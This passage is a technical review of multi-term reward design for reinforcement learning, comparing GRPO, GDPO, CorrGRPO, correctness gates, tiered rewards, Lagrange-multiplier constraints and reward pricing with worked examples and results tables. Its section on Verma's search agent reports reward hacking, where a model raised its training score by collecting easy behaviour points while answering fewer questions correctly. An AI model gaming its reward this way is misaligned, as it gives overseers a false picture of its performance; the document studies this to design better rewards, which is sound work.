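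GDPO does not always separate such responses either. The paper states that GDPO would give nonzero advantages to three responses that each total 1, where the first two pass only the first term and the third passes only the second. But the standardised scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 on the first term, and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 on the second, so each response's two scores sum to zero. With two equally weighted pass-or-fail terms, GDPO can separate responses with equal totals only if another response in the group has a different total.

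Suppose a group has one correct but long response, two short but wrong ones, and one that is both long and wrong. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO gives the correct one 0.73 and the short ones 0.42, because correctness is rarer in this group. If brevity had been rarer, the short responses would have got the higher advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that responses with equal weighted totals can get different advantages when each term is standardised separately, and presents this as a benefit because the update retains more information. Calling it a benefit is reasonable if the weights were arbitrary. But if a designer chose them as exchange rates between the terms, responses with equal totals are meant to be equally good, and GDPO's unequal advantages contradict that choice.

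### Results on tool calling and mathematics

Liu and colleagues used the format and correctness terms described in the previous section to train two models to call external tools. They used four responses per question and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
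| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Training itself accounted for most of the improvement. Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised accuracy by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger, and improved format by less than a point for the larger model. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation failed completely on format, although it separates the two cases in the example as well as GDPO does.

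In the mathematics experiments, one term gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave a reward of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition problems, with 16 responses per problem, and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives results for AIME, an American mathematics competition, and average accuracy across all five.

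| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% | 51.7% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% | 51.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7% | 71.3% | 71.8% |
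| | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% | 70.6% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% | 70.9% |

On AIME, all three models were most accurate before training. Training mainly made the responses shorter, which reduced accuracy on these hard problems. GDPO reduced it less than GRPO. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all 15.

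On coding problems where the reward had three terms (tests passed, length and absence of bugs), the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's responses were overlong or buggy less often on all four benchmarks.

### An exchange rate that changes with every group

Standardising removes the effect of units, but it replaces it with an effect of the group. For the delivery robot, the standardised sum sets the price of a collision, in parcels, at

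(weight of collisions / weight of deliveries) × (spread of deliveries / spread of collisions)

Both spreads are calculated from the runs being compared, so the number of parcels that one collision offsets changes whenever the group does. If the company gives collisions twice the weight of deliveries and compares the careful run with the reckless one, the spreads are 2.5 parcels and 1.5 collisions, so one collision offsets 3.3 parcels. This is above the minimum of 5/3, so the careful run ranks first. The company then adds a disastrous run with 92 parcels and 30 collisions to the group.

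| Run | Parcels | Collisions | Advantage with two runs | Advantage with three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reckless | 95 | 3 | −1.00 | 2.48 |
| Disastrous | 92 | 30 | | −2.98 |

The reckless run now ranks above the careful one, although neither has changed. The third run raised the spread of collisions to 13.5, so each collision now cancels out only 0.3 parcels. GRPO cannot produce this reversal, because it subtracts the same number from every total and divides all the results by another.

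*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) replaces scores with ranks, giving each response the share of the other responses it beats on a criterion. This puts every criterion on a scale from 0 to 1 and limits the effect of outliers, but it discards how much better one response is than another. The gap between two responses also still depends on the others in the group. If a third response falls between them on one criterion but not on another, the gap is twice as large on the first criterion.

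A term on which almost all responses score the same causes a different distortion. If 15 of 16 responses pass a check, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24. After normalisation, each pass scores about 0.26 and the one failure scores −3.87. When half the responses pass, a failure scores only −1.

Suppose eight of 16 mathematics answers are correct, and one of the correct answers is the only overlong one. The designer cares more about correctness than length, so gives length a weight of 0.5. In the plain sum, the long correct answer scores 1 and a short wrong answer scores 0.5. In GDPO, before the final step, the long correct answer scores 1 − 0.5 × 3.87 = −0.94 and a short wrong answer scores −1 + 0.5 × 0.26 = −0.87. The long correct answer therefore ranks below the wrong ones, even though the designer gave correctness more weight.

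This may help explain GDPO's results on length. Nearly all responses came within the length limit after about 100 training steps, and after that a rare overlong response would have received a heavy penalty. A designer might welcome heavy penalties for rare violations of a rule that must never be broken, such as a safety check.

Standardising magnifies noise in the same way. If a judge gives two responses 0.500 and 0.501 for style, their standardised scores are −1 and 1, as if one were clearly better. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, relies on a small constant in the denominator to steady terms that hardly vary. This works when every score is identical, because the numerator is zero. But one failure in 16 gives a spread of 0.24, which a small constant barely changes. The constant would have to be about as large as the smallest difference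 that matters, so choosing it would require knowing the term's scale. The fixed means and spreads that Ichihara and colleagues tried avoid both the reversals and the magnification if they suit the task.

Even without these distortions, equal influence may not be what the designer wants. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to act as caregivers, objects that GDPO treats safety as just one of five standardised terms. If the five are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each has a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage, so a harmful response can outscore a safe one by doing well on the other four. GDPO lets the designer weight the terms, but Liu and colleagues found that modest changes to the weights did not reliably set priorities.

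### Keeping the ratios between terms

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, considered standardising each term and decided against it, because it would erase the terms' relative scale. Their method calculates a separate advantage for each term, subtracts its mean, and divides all the terms by the same number, the standard deviation of their sum:

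Âₖ = (Aₖ − mean of Aₖ) / √(sum of all the terms' variances and covariances)

The summed advantage then has a spread of 1, which keeps the size of the updates steady. If two independent terms have weighted spreads of 10 and 1, this method divides both by 10.05 and leaves the ratio at ten to one, whereas GDPO would make it one to one. The rescaling therefore preserves the ratio between terms whether it was chosen carefully or arose by accident.

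Munn and colleagues handle conflicts between terms in a separate step. For each term they compute a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. They also divide the terms into task terms, such as reaching a goal, and regularisers, such as a penalty for using too much force. When a regulariser's gradient opposes a task gradient, they remove the opposing part:

g′ = g − ((g · t) / |t|²) t

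Here t is the task gradient and g is the regulariser's. If t is (1, 0) and g is (−2, 1), their plain sum is (−1, 1), which worsens task performance. The correction changes g to (0, 1), and the sum becomes (1, 1). If g were ten times larger, the corrected g would be (0, 10), which still does not oppose the task. The correction therefore protects the task from a badly scaled regulariser, though an oversized one can still dominate the update in other directions.

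On 13 simulated robot tasks, the method improved on standard training by an average of 4.6%, with larger gains where the gradients conflicted more. With more objectives, standard training also tended to settle on optimising a single term. These results are for the whole method, so they do not show how much the rescaling contributed.

CorrGRPO, from Hu and colleagues, keeps the ratios for language models. It divides the weighted sum by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between terms, counting each term's correlation with itself as 1. This keeps responses to the same prompt in the order that the weights give them and changes only the strength of each group's update. Unlike GRPO, CorrGRPO is sensitive to the scale of the whole reward. Multiplying every term by ten makes the advantages ten times larger, because the correlations stay the same.

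### How GDPO has fared in other hands

Hu and colleagues also tested GDPO independently. They trained coding models of four sizes with a reward of seven weighted terms, ranging from correct format to passing every test. The table gives the average share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
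| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO was level with GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest. Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, CorrGRPO, so their figures for it should be read with some caution, but they had no obvious reason to favour GRPO over GDPO. Several of their terms also depend on one another, because code must compile to run and must run to pass its tests. Standardising gives correlated terms extra influence, which may have hurt GDPO here.

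Other groups adopted GDPO in 2026. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, uses it because terms with high variance can dominate a plain sum. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. Verma's handbook, by contrast, titles its chapter on GDPO "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

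## Giving the main term priority

Designers often know which term matters most without knowing how much more it matters. For a language model that answers questions, a correct answer should usually outrank a wrong one, however brief and well formatted the wrong one is. A weighted sum can guarantee this for individual responses if correctness adds more to the total than the other terms combined can change it.

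### When a weighted sum ranks by the main term first

Suppose two responses differ on the main term. The better one leads by at least w₁*g*, where w₁ is the main term's weight and *g* is the smallest gap between two of its values. The other terms can cut that lead by at most their combined weighted range. The sum therefore always ranks by the main term first if

w₁*g* > w₂ρ₂ + w₃ρ₃ + … + wₙρₙ

where each ρ is the difference between a term's highest and lowest values. If a correct answer is worth 1, good style up to 0.2 and brevity up to 0.1, the condition holds because 1 is more than 0.3. The worst correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.3.

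The ranges have to be measured over a whole run, so a bonus of 0.01 per step has a range of 10 over 1,000 steps. The condition is harder to meet when the main term is graded. If correctness is scored in hundredths, the smallest gap between two scores is 0.01, and the weight on correctness would have to exceed 30 for that gap to outrank extras worth 0.3. If correctness can take any value between 0 and 1, there is no smallest gap, and no weight is large enough.

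Strict priority can also be the wrong aim. To make avoiding a collision outrank any day's deliveries, the delivery company would need to set the collision penalty above 100 parcels. But once the penalty passes 90 parcels, staying parked scores higher than a good day with one collision.

### Average scores still allow trades

Training compares policies by their average scores, so a policy that does worse on the main term can still score higher overall, even when the condition holds. If the extras are again worth up to 0.3, a policy that is right 90% of the time and always collects them averages 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.20, which beats the 0.95 of a policy that is right 95% of the time and never collects them.

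Gating changes this trade-off by counting the extra terms only when, or to the extent that, the main term is satisfied.

| Policy | Plain sum | Extras only on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, all extras | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Right 95% of the time, no extras | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right 20% of the time, no extras | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Never right, all extras | 0.30 | 0 |

The first policy still beats the second under gating, by 1.17 to 0.95, so a trade-off remains. But wrong answers now earn nothing, which matters most when correct answers are scarce. Under the plain sum, a policy can raise its score by giving up as many as 30 percentage points of accuracy to collect the extras, whatever its starting accuracy. Under gating, the extras multiply its score by 1.3, so it gains only if it gives up less than 23% of its correct answers. That is about 22 points for a policy that is right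 95% of the time, but only about 2 points for one that is right 10% of the time.

No reward can rule out such trades completely. Suppose a designer would never accept any loss of accuracy for any gain in style. Let A be a correct answer in good style, B a correct answer in poor style and C a wrong answer. The continuity condition of the utility theorem requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. This designer ranks every mixture that includes C below B, because it is less accurate, and ranks A alone above B. No mixture is equal to B, so no expected return can represent this preference.

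### A search agent with five reward terms

Verma's handbook describes in detail a search agent, a language model with 4 billion parameters, that sacrificed its main reward term to score higher on others. Verma had noticed that an agent that searched and one that relied on memory could give equally many correct answers, but expected only the one that searched to cope with unfamiliar questions. The reward therefore covered behaviour as well as correctness.

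The correctness term was F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A grounding term rewarded answers that matched the retrieved passages. Three penalties discouraged excessive tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. The first version of the reward was a weighted sum of all five terms.

| Training step | Training score | Exact match on held-out questions | Other observations |
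|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses too long and cut off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Maximum length had been doubled |

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose while the agent got fewer answers right. Verma concludes that the agent was collecting the behaviour points, which were easier to earn than correct answers. The handbook describes the agent as learning to search a lot, but its figures show about one query per question by step 1,000, which a penalty on tool calls would encourage.

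When responses began running past the length limit, Verma suspected that truncation was causing the collapse and doubled the limit. The collapse came back, so Verma blamed the form of the reward and argued that new weights would only move the problem elsewhere. That argument is too strong, because smaller weights on the other terms would have reduced how much correctness the agent could give up and still increase its total reward. However, no weights could have given F1 strict priority, because F1 is graded.

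### The correctness gate

Verma's solution was to multiply the behaviour terms by a gate that depends on F1:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − cost − redundancy − action penalty)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and each behaviour term includes its weight.

| F1 | Gate, F1 × σ(F1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 |

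Suppose good grounding is worth 0.3 and the penalties are zero. A completely wrong but well-grounded answer scores 0.3 in the plain sum and 0 with the gate. A fully correct and well-grounded answer scores 1 + 0.731 × 0.3 = 1.22 with the gate. As F1 goes from 0 to 1, σ only rises from 0.50 to 0.73, so the gate is similar to multiplying by F1.

The gate also cancels the penalties on wrong answers. A wrong answer after twenty malformed tool calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer after one sensible search. A fully correct answer scores below 0, and so ranks beneath a wrong one, if its penalties exceed its grounding reward by more than 1.37. A later chapter of the handbook, on agents that fill in web forms, keeps penalties for invalid, unsafe and repeated actions outside the gate, so the gate doesn't cancel them.

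The handbook gives inconsistent advice on the shape of the gate. The chapter that introduces the gate recommends a smooth one over a hard one, which switches the behaviour terms fully on or off at some level of correctness. The chapter on combining rewards lists "full gating (hard)" as the strategy that worked for the search agent, but prints the formula for the smooth gate. The web-form chapter recommends a hard gate once the model sometimes succeeds and a softer one before that.

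Verma argues for the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. Methods such as GRPO do not need this, since they use only the reward's value for each response. The better reason is that a smooth gate gives a partly correct answer some credit for good behaviour. When correctness is either 0 or 1, the two designs are effectively the same, because the smooth gate takes only the values 0 and 0.731.

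### What the tests of the gate support

Verma then changed the structure of the reward and training one part at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | Collapsed, with excessive tool calls; stopped around step 600 |
| Plain sum, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gated reward without Clip-Cov | Survived, but accuracy zigzagged |
| Constant gate | Did worst |

(Clip-Cov is a technique that stops the model's choices from narrowing too quickly.)

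The second row shows that training on a plain sum did not always collapse as it had originally, so Verma credits the gate with improving learning rather than preventing collapse. The last row is hard to reconcile with the claim that the weights were not the problem. If a constant gate ignores correctness, it gives another plain sum with different weights, yet it did worse than the first one.

Verma also tried removing individual terms. The run without grounding ran out of memory around step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty around step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started. There is therefore little evidence about which behaviour terms the agent needed.

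Another four runs standardised each term separately instead of adding the terms first. Verma calls this method GDPO, but says it differs from the one Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA.

| Run | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five standardised terms | Failed |
| G2 | Terms for search strategy | Unstable, crashed |
| G3 | Gated strategy terms | No learning; ran out of memory around step 213 |
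| G4 | Budgeted marginal utility | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma's explanation is that standardising made correctness no more important than redundancy, and that correlated terms pulled the updates in conflicting directions. The first part follows arithmetically, because five uncorrelated standardised terms have equal influence. But only G1 tested the plain version of the idea, and two of the other three runs failed for technical reasons, so these runs are weak evidence against standardising in general.

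The measurements were noisy too. Verma at first chose between versions of the agent using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. One version scored 66.7% on a trivia dataset with this small sample and 55.6% with 500 questions. Two evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the conflict. The 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in exact match that revealed the reward hacking.

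Training runs also vary by chance, and Verma puts the standard deviation between repeated runs at about 5 points. Establishing a 7-point difference between two reward designs takes about eight runs of each by Verma's formula, but the ablations appear to be single runs. The case clearly shows how a training score can rise while accuracy falls, but it gives only tentative evidence of how much the gate helped.

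### Paying for brevity only on correct answers

Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on priorities, using the 7-billion-parameter model and the mathematics problems described earlier. The original reward weighted correctness and length equally, so a short wrong answer scored the same as a long correct one. They tried to give correctness priority in two ways, first by lowering the weight on length and then by rewarding brevity only in correct answers.

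| Response | Equal weights | Length weight 0.5 | Brevity paid only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any length weight below 1 satisfies the priority condition, but lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 moved the share of overlong responses on AIME by no more than 0.4 points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that shortening a response is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the model learns to shorten responses first whatever the weights.

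GRPO's division by the spread may add to the problem. When every response to a prompt is wrong, only length differs, so a length weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. (Liu and colleagues also used a sampling method meant to replace uninformative groups, which may have removed some of these cases.)

Paying for brevity only on correct answers had a much larger effect.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
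|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, original length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, original length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

With GDPO, the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's accuracy before training. But overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, probably because the model no longer gained anything by keeping wrong answers short. With GRPO, AIME accuracy also rose, but average accuracy across the five benchmarks did not change. The length weight also became more useful, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 under the conditional reward steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

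The condition also prevents the earlier reversal, where GDPO ranked a rare overlong correct answer below the wrong ones. Wrong answers now earn nothing for length, so a correct answer scores at least as high as a wrong one on both terms. It therefore can't rank lower, whatever positive weights are used and however the terms are standardised.

### Learning when every answer is wrong

A gate usually gives no signal when success is very rare. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples 16 responses, all 16 will be wrong 85% of the time. A fully gated reward then gives each of them 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 10%, all 16 will be wrong 19% of the time.

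Verma suggests first training on examples of good answers, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems. For web agents, the handbook divides the reward into three kinds of term. Rewards for valid formatting and penalties for unsafe or repeated actions always apply. Rewards for progress require checking the page, such as whether the form contains the right values, and not just whether the agent clicked on the form. Rewards for efficiency apply only after success or confirmed progress.

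Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, instead let a reward model compare wrong answers with one another, but not with correct ones. Their method, HERO, starts with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the reference. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately among the answers that pass and those that fail:

- Wrong answers score −α + 2α*s*.
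- Correct answers score 1 − β + 2β*s*.

Here *s* runs from 0 for the lowest reward-model score among those answers to 1 for the highest. With α and β both set to 0.1, wrong answers score from −0.1 to 0.1 and correct ones from 0.9 to 1.1, so a wrong answer cannot outrank a correct one, whatever its reward-model score.

The formula keeps the two bands apart only if α + β is less than 1. Tao and colleagues allow each to be as high as 1. If both were 0.6, the best wrong answer would score 0.6 and the worst correct one 0.4. The widths they discuss in their tests, from 0.05 to 0.2, are well below this limit.

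They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems whose answers were easy to check. The table gives average accuracy on two kinds of test.

| Reward | Easy-to-check problems | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Some of this gain came from the bands and some from HERO giving more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without that weighting, HERO still scored 60.8% on the easy-to-check problems. Differences among wrong answers helped more than differences among correct ones, which fits the idea that the former supply a signal where the checker has none.

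The bands also preserve the checker's mistakes. The best rule-based checker tested recognised only 68% of the correct answers in a set of 750 responses to problems chosen because they were hard to check. HERO would rank the correct answers it missed below every answer that passed. Wider bands worked better on a mixture of problems that included many the checker handled badly, while the narrowest worked best on problems that were easy to check.

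GRPO also weakens the limit on the reward model. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect of the band's width. The reward model then determines the whole update for that prompt, and the band no longer reduces the effect of its errors.

### Tiers of good and bad states

*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to tasks in which a system moves between states, some better than others. The simplest version has three tiers: obstacles, ordinary background states and goals. A run ends at an obstacle or a goal. Giving obstacles the lowest reward and goals the highest is not enough.

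Zhou and colleagues tested it on the grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, where a robot tries to reach one exit and avoid another. They drew 1,000 random sets of rewards that put the three tiers in the right order. In 90.5% of cases, the best policy under those rewards was dominated: another policy did at least as well at every point in time, both at reaching the first exit and at avoiding the second, and did strictly better on at least one of these at some point.

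Their remedy compares each final reward with the total from staying in the background forever. With a discount factor γ, a reward loses the fraction 1 − γ of its value for each step of delay, so a background reward *r* collected forever is worth *r*/(1 − γ). The rule is

obstacle reward < background reward / (1 − γ) < goal reward

If γ is 0.9 and each background step has a reward of −1, wandering forever has a return of −10. An obstacle reward of −5 keeps the rewards in the right order but breaks the rule, because hitting the obstacle is better than wandering forever. The rule holds if the obstacle reward is −20 and the goal reward is 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that when the rule holds, the best policy is never dominated, whatever the layout of the environment.

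The guarantee rules out dominated policies, but it does not settle how much risk is acceptable when choosing between a faster policy and a safer one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the intersection reward that Knox and colleagues examined satisfies the rule, because waiting forever is worth −1, between −10 for a collision and 1 for a crossing. Yet using their indifference-point test, which leaves out discounting, they found that the reward tolerates about one crash in six crossings.

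For more tiers, Zhou and colleagues keep every reward at or below zero and require each tier's reward to be lower than the next better tier's reward divided by 1 − γ. In one version with γ = 0.95, penalties therefore grow about twentyfold per tier, and the rewards for six tiers can be 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1, −842.1 and −16,842.1.

Such large differences make the upper tiers hard to tell apart. Neural-network training usually needs rewards of moderate size, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled theirs to run from −1 to 0. Doing the same to the six rewards above puts the second-best tier at −0.000006 and the third-best at −0.0001. In a simulated maze of four rooms, learning was fastest with five tiers, slower with seven and slower still with nine. They attribute the slowdown to the rescaling, which made the higher tiers almost indistinguishable.

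Likewise, in a weighted sum, a main term with a very large weight accounts for nearly all the variation in the total, so the minor terms have little effect on training except when behaviours tie on the main term.

Designers can also set priorities by comparing runs instead of choosing weights. Yu, Wu and Ke (2026), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, describe each task by pass-or-fail tests and graded measures. Their method compares two runs on the tests first, generally ranks the run that passes more tests higher, and uses the graded measures to break ties. It then fits a return function to these comparisons. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat handwritten rewards.

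If some policy can pass every test on every run, it maximises any return function that gives all passing runs the same top score, so the gaps below that score do not affect which policy is best. The gaps matter when no policy can always pass, because the system must choose which failures to risk, and the order of the tests does not determine how much risk is worth taking.

### Constraints as self-adjusting weights

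Sometimes a secondary term only has to stay within a limit, such as the delivery company's limit of 1.5 collisions a day on average. No fixed reward can express such a limit, but a training procedure can enforce it by adjusting the collision penalty as it runs.

The adjustable penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the reward parcels − λ × collisions.
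2. Raise λ if collisions are above the limit, and lower it if they are below, but never below zero.

Suppose the robot can choose between the careful run, with 90 parcels and no collisions, and the reckless run, with 95 parcels and 3 collisions. λ starts at 0 and changes each round by 0.1 times the excess over the limit. The robot begins with the reckless run, which exceeds the limit by 1.5, so λ rises by 0.15 a round. After 12 rounds it reaches 1.8. The reckless run now scores 89.6 and the careful run 90, so the robot switches. Collisions fall below the limit, λ drops to 1.65, and the robot switches back.

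From then on the robot alternates between the two runs, averaging 92.5 parcels and 1.5 collisions, which is the best it can do within the limit. The multiplier hovers around 5/3, the penalty at which the two runs tie. The company's limit therefore implies a penalty of about 5/3 per collision, and the company can ask whether that is too low. The robot never settles on one policy, which is a weakness of the method.

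*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this kind of problem in language-model training. Its formula adds the constrained terms to the reward in the same way as the others, but training adjusts their multipliers, while the designer sets the ordinary weights. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of helpfulness minus a multiplier times harm, and caps the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, so the designer must again choose its size.

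*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier, λ, to control the length of mathematical answers. A correct answer earns 1, and a response of L tokens loses λ × (L − B)/B if it exceeds the budget B. Training raises λ when the average response is over budget and lowers it when the average is under. An earlier version of the penalty also rewarded responses shorter than the budget, and the model soon began giving extremely short, useless answers.

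If λ grew too large, a short wrong answer could outrank a long correct one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore derive a ceiling for λ of B/(M − B), where B is the token budget and M is the maximum response length. With a budget of 1,500 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 0.6. At that value, the longest correct answer scores 1 − 0.6 × 2,500/1,500 = 0, the same as a short wrong one. Any smaller λ gives the correct answer a higher score. This applies the priority condition to a weight that changes during training. Unlike a gate, the ceiling allows the length penalty to apply to wrong answers too.

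They compared the method with ordinary GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO on correctness alone | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

Halving the budget lowered accuracy by about 3 points, so the designer still has to choose between accuracy and brevity. But a token budget is easier to choose than a weight, because the designer can set it to the response length they want. Test responses were longer than the budget on average, partly because the model could write up to 32,000 tokens in testing but only 4,000 in training.

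Both LACONIC and the delivery company limit an average, which permits serious violations as long as they are rare. A robot that has no collisions on nine days and 15 on the tenth meets a limit of 1.5 a day.

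## Choosing weights from judgements about behaviour

Gates, tiers and limits reduce the number of weights a designer has to choose, but rarely to zero. Each remaining weight sets an exchange rate, such as ten parcels for one collision. This rate expresses what the delivery company wants, so training cannot supply it. Designers have taken such rates from prices, observations of trained systems, people's rankings of behaviour and, more recently, language models.

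### Pricing outcomes in money

If every outcome has a price, a designer can add the terms without weights. Knox and colleagues suggest scoring a drive by how much it changes the expected net profit of everyone it affects, with prices based on what people are willing to pay. The US Department of Transportation even puts a price on the risk of death. Its value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020. This value applies to small changes in risk, so cutting the chance of a death by one in a million is worth $11.60.

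Suppose a slower route takes three minutes longer and cuts the chance of a death by one in ten million. At $11.6 million per death, the lower risk is worth $1.16. If the passenger values time at $15 an hour, the delay costs $0.75, so the slower route ranks higher. If a completed trip is worth $20 more than staying parked, the same value per death means that driving breaks even at 580,000 successful trips per fatal crash.

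Other outcomes are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours with the police and courts, or prison for the driver, and it also burdens the people who enforce the law. Some of these consequences would be counted twice if the reward had a separate term for collisions. A car that brakes late may frighten its passengers, even if they were never in danger. Surveying them after every ride would be disruptive and their answers might be biased, so Knox and colleagues ask if it would be better to record whether passengers use the service again.

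Even progress towards the destination has no fixed value per kilometre. A service that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for commuting.

Because the prices apply to outcomes, they still work when a car behaves unexpectedly, as long as the list of outcomes is complete. Any outcome missing from the list has a price of zero. A price can also be wrong outside the range of risks for which people agreed to it. Someone who accepts a tiny risk of death for a few dollars would not accept certain death for $11.6 million. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system trained with a reward measured in money.

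### Tuning by trial and error

All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched the car drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

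The method relies on the designer recognising good behaviour on sight, which designers can often do. But the designer sees only what one learning algorithm did in the situations tested. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning shaping rewards, or when the designer comes to understand the task differently by watching the system.

Booth and colleagues tested how well experts design rewards for a task small enough to solve exactly. In the task, called Hungry-Thirsty, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and stays thirsty until it drinks. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

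Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. There was a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under the reward did worse than the best policy for the true score. Twenty-five of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when the two were as far apart as possible.

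### How an overvalued term keeps the agent at the water

One participant's reward worked in the easy layout but failed in the hard one.

| State | True score | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The best state has the highest reward and the worst state the lowest, but the agent can still collect nearly 0.5 per step by standing at the water and drinking. To do better, it has to walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, and walk back.

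A simplified calculation shows when the trip is worthwhile. The agent gets thirsty after ten steps on average. If the food is nine steps away, the agent gets thirsty before arriving 61% of the time and has to turn back. An average round trip has 6.1 steps out, 3.9 steps of eating, 6.1 steps back and one drink. The agent earns 0.5 on each step out, 1 on each step of eating and −0.05 on each other step, for a total of about 6.6 over 17.1 steps.

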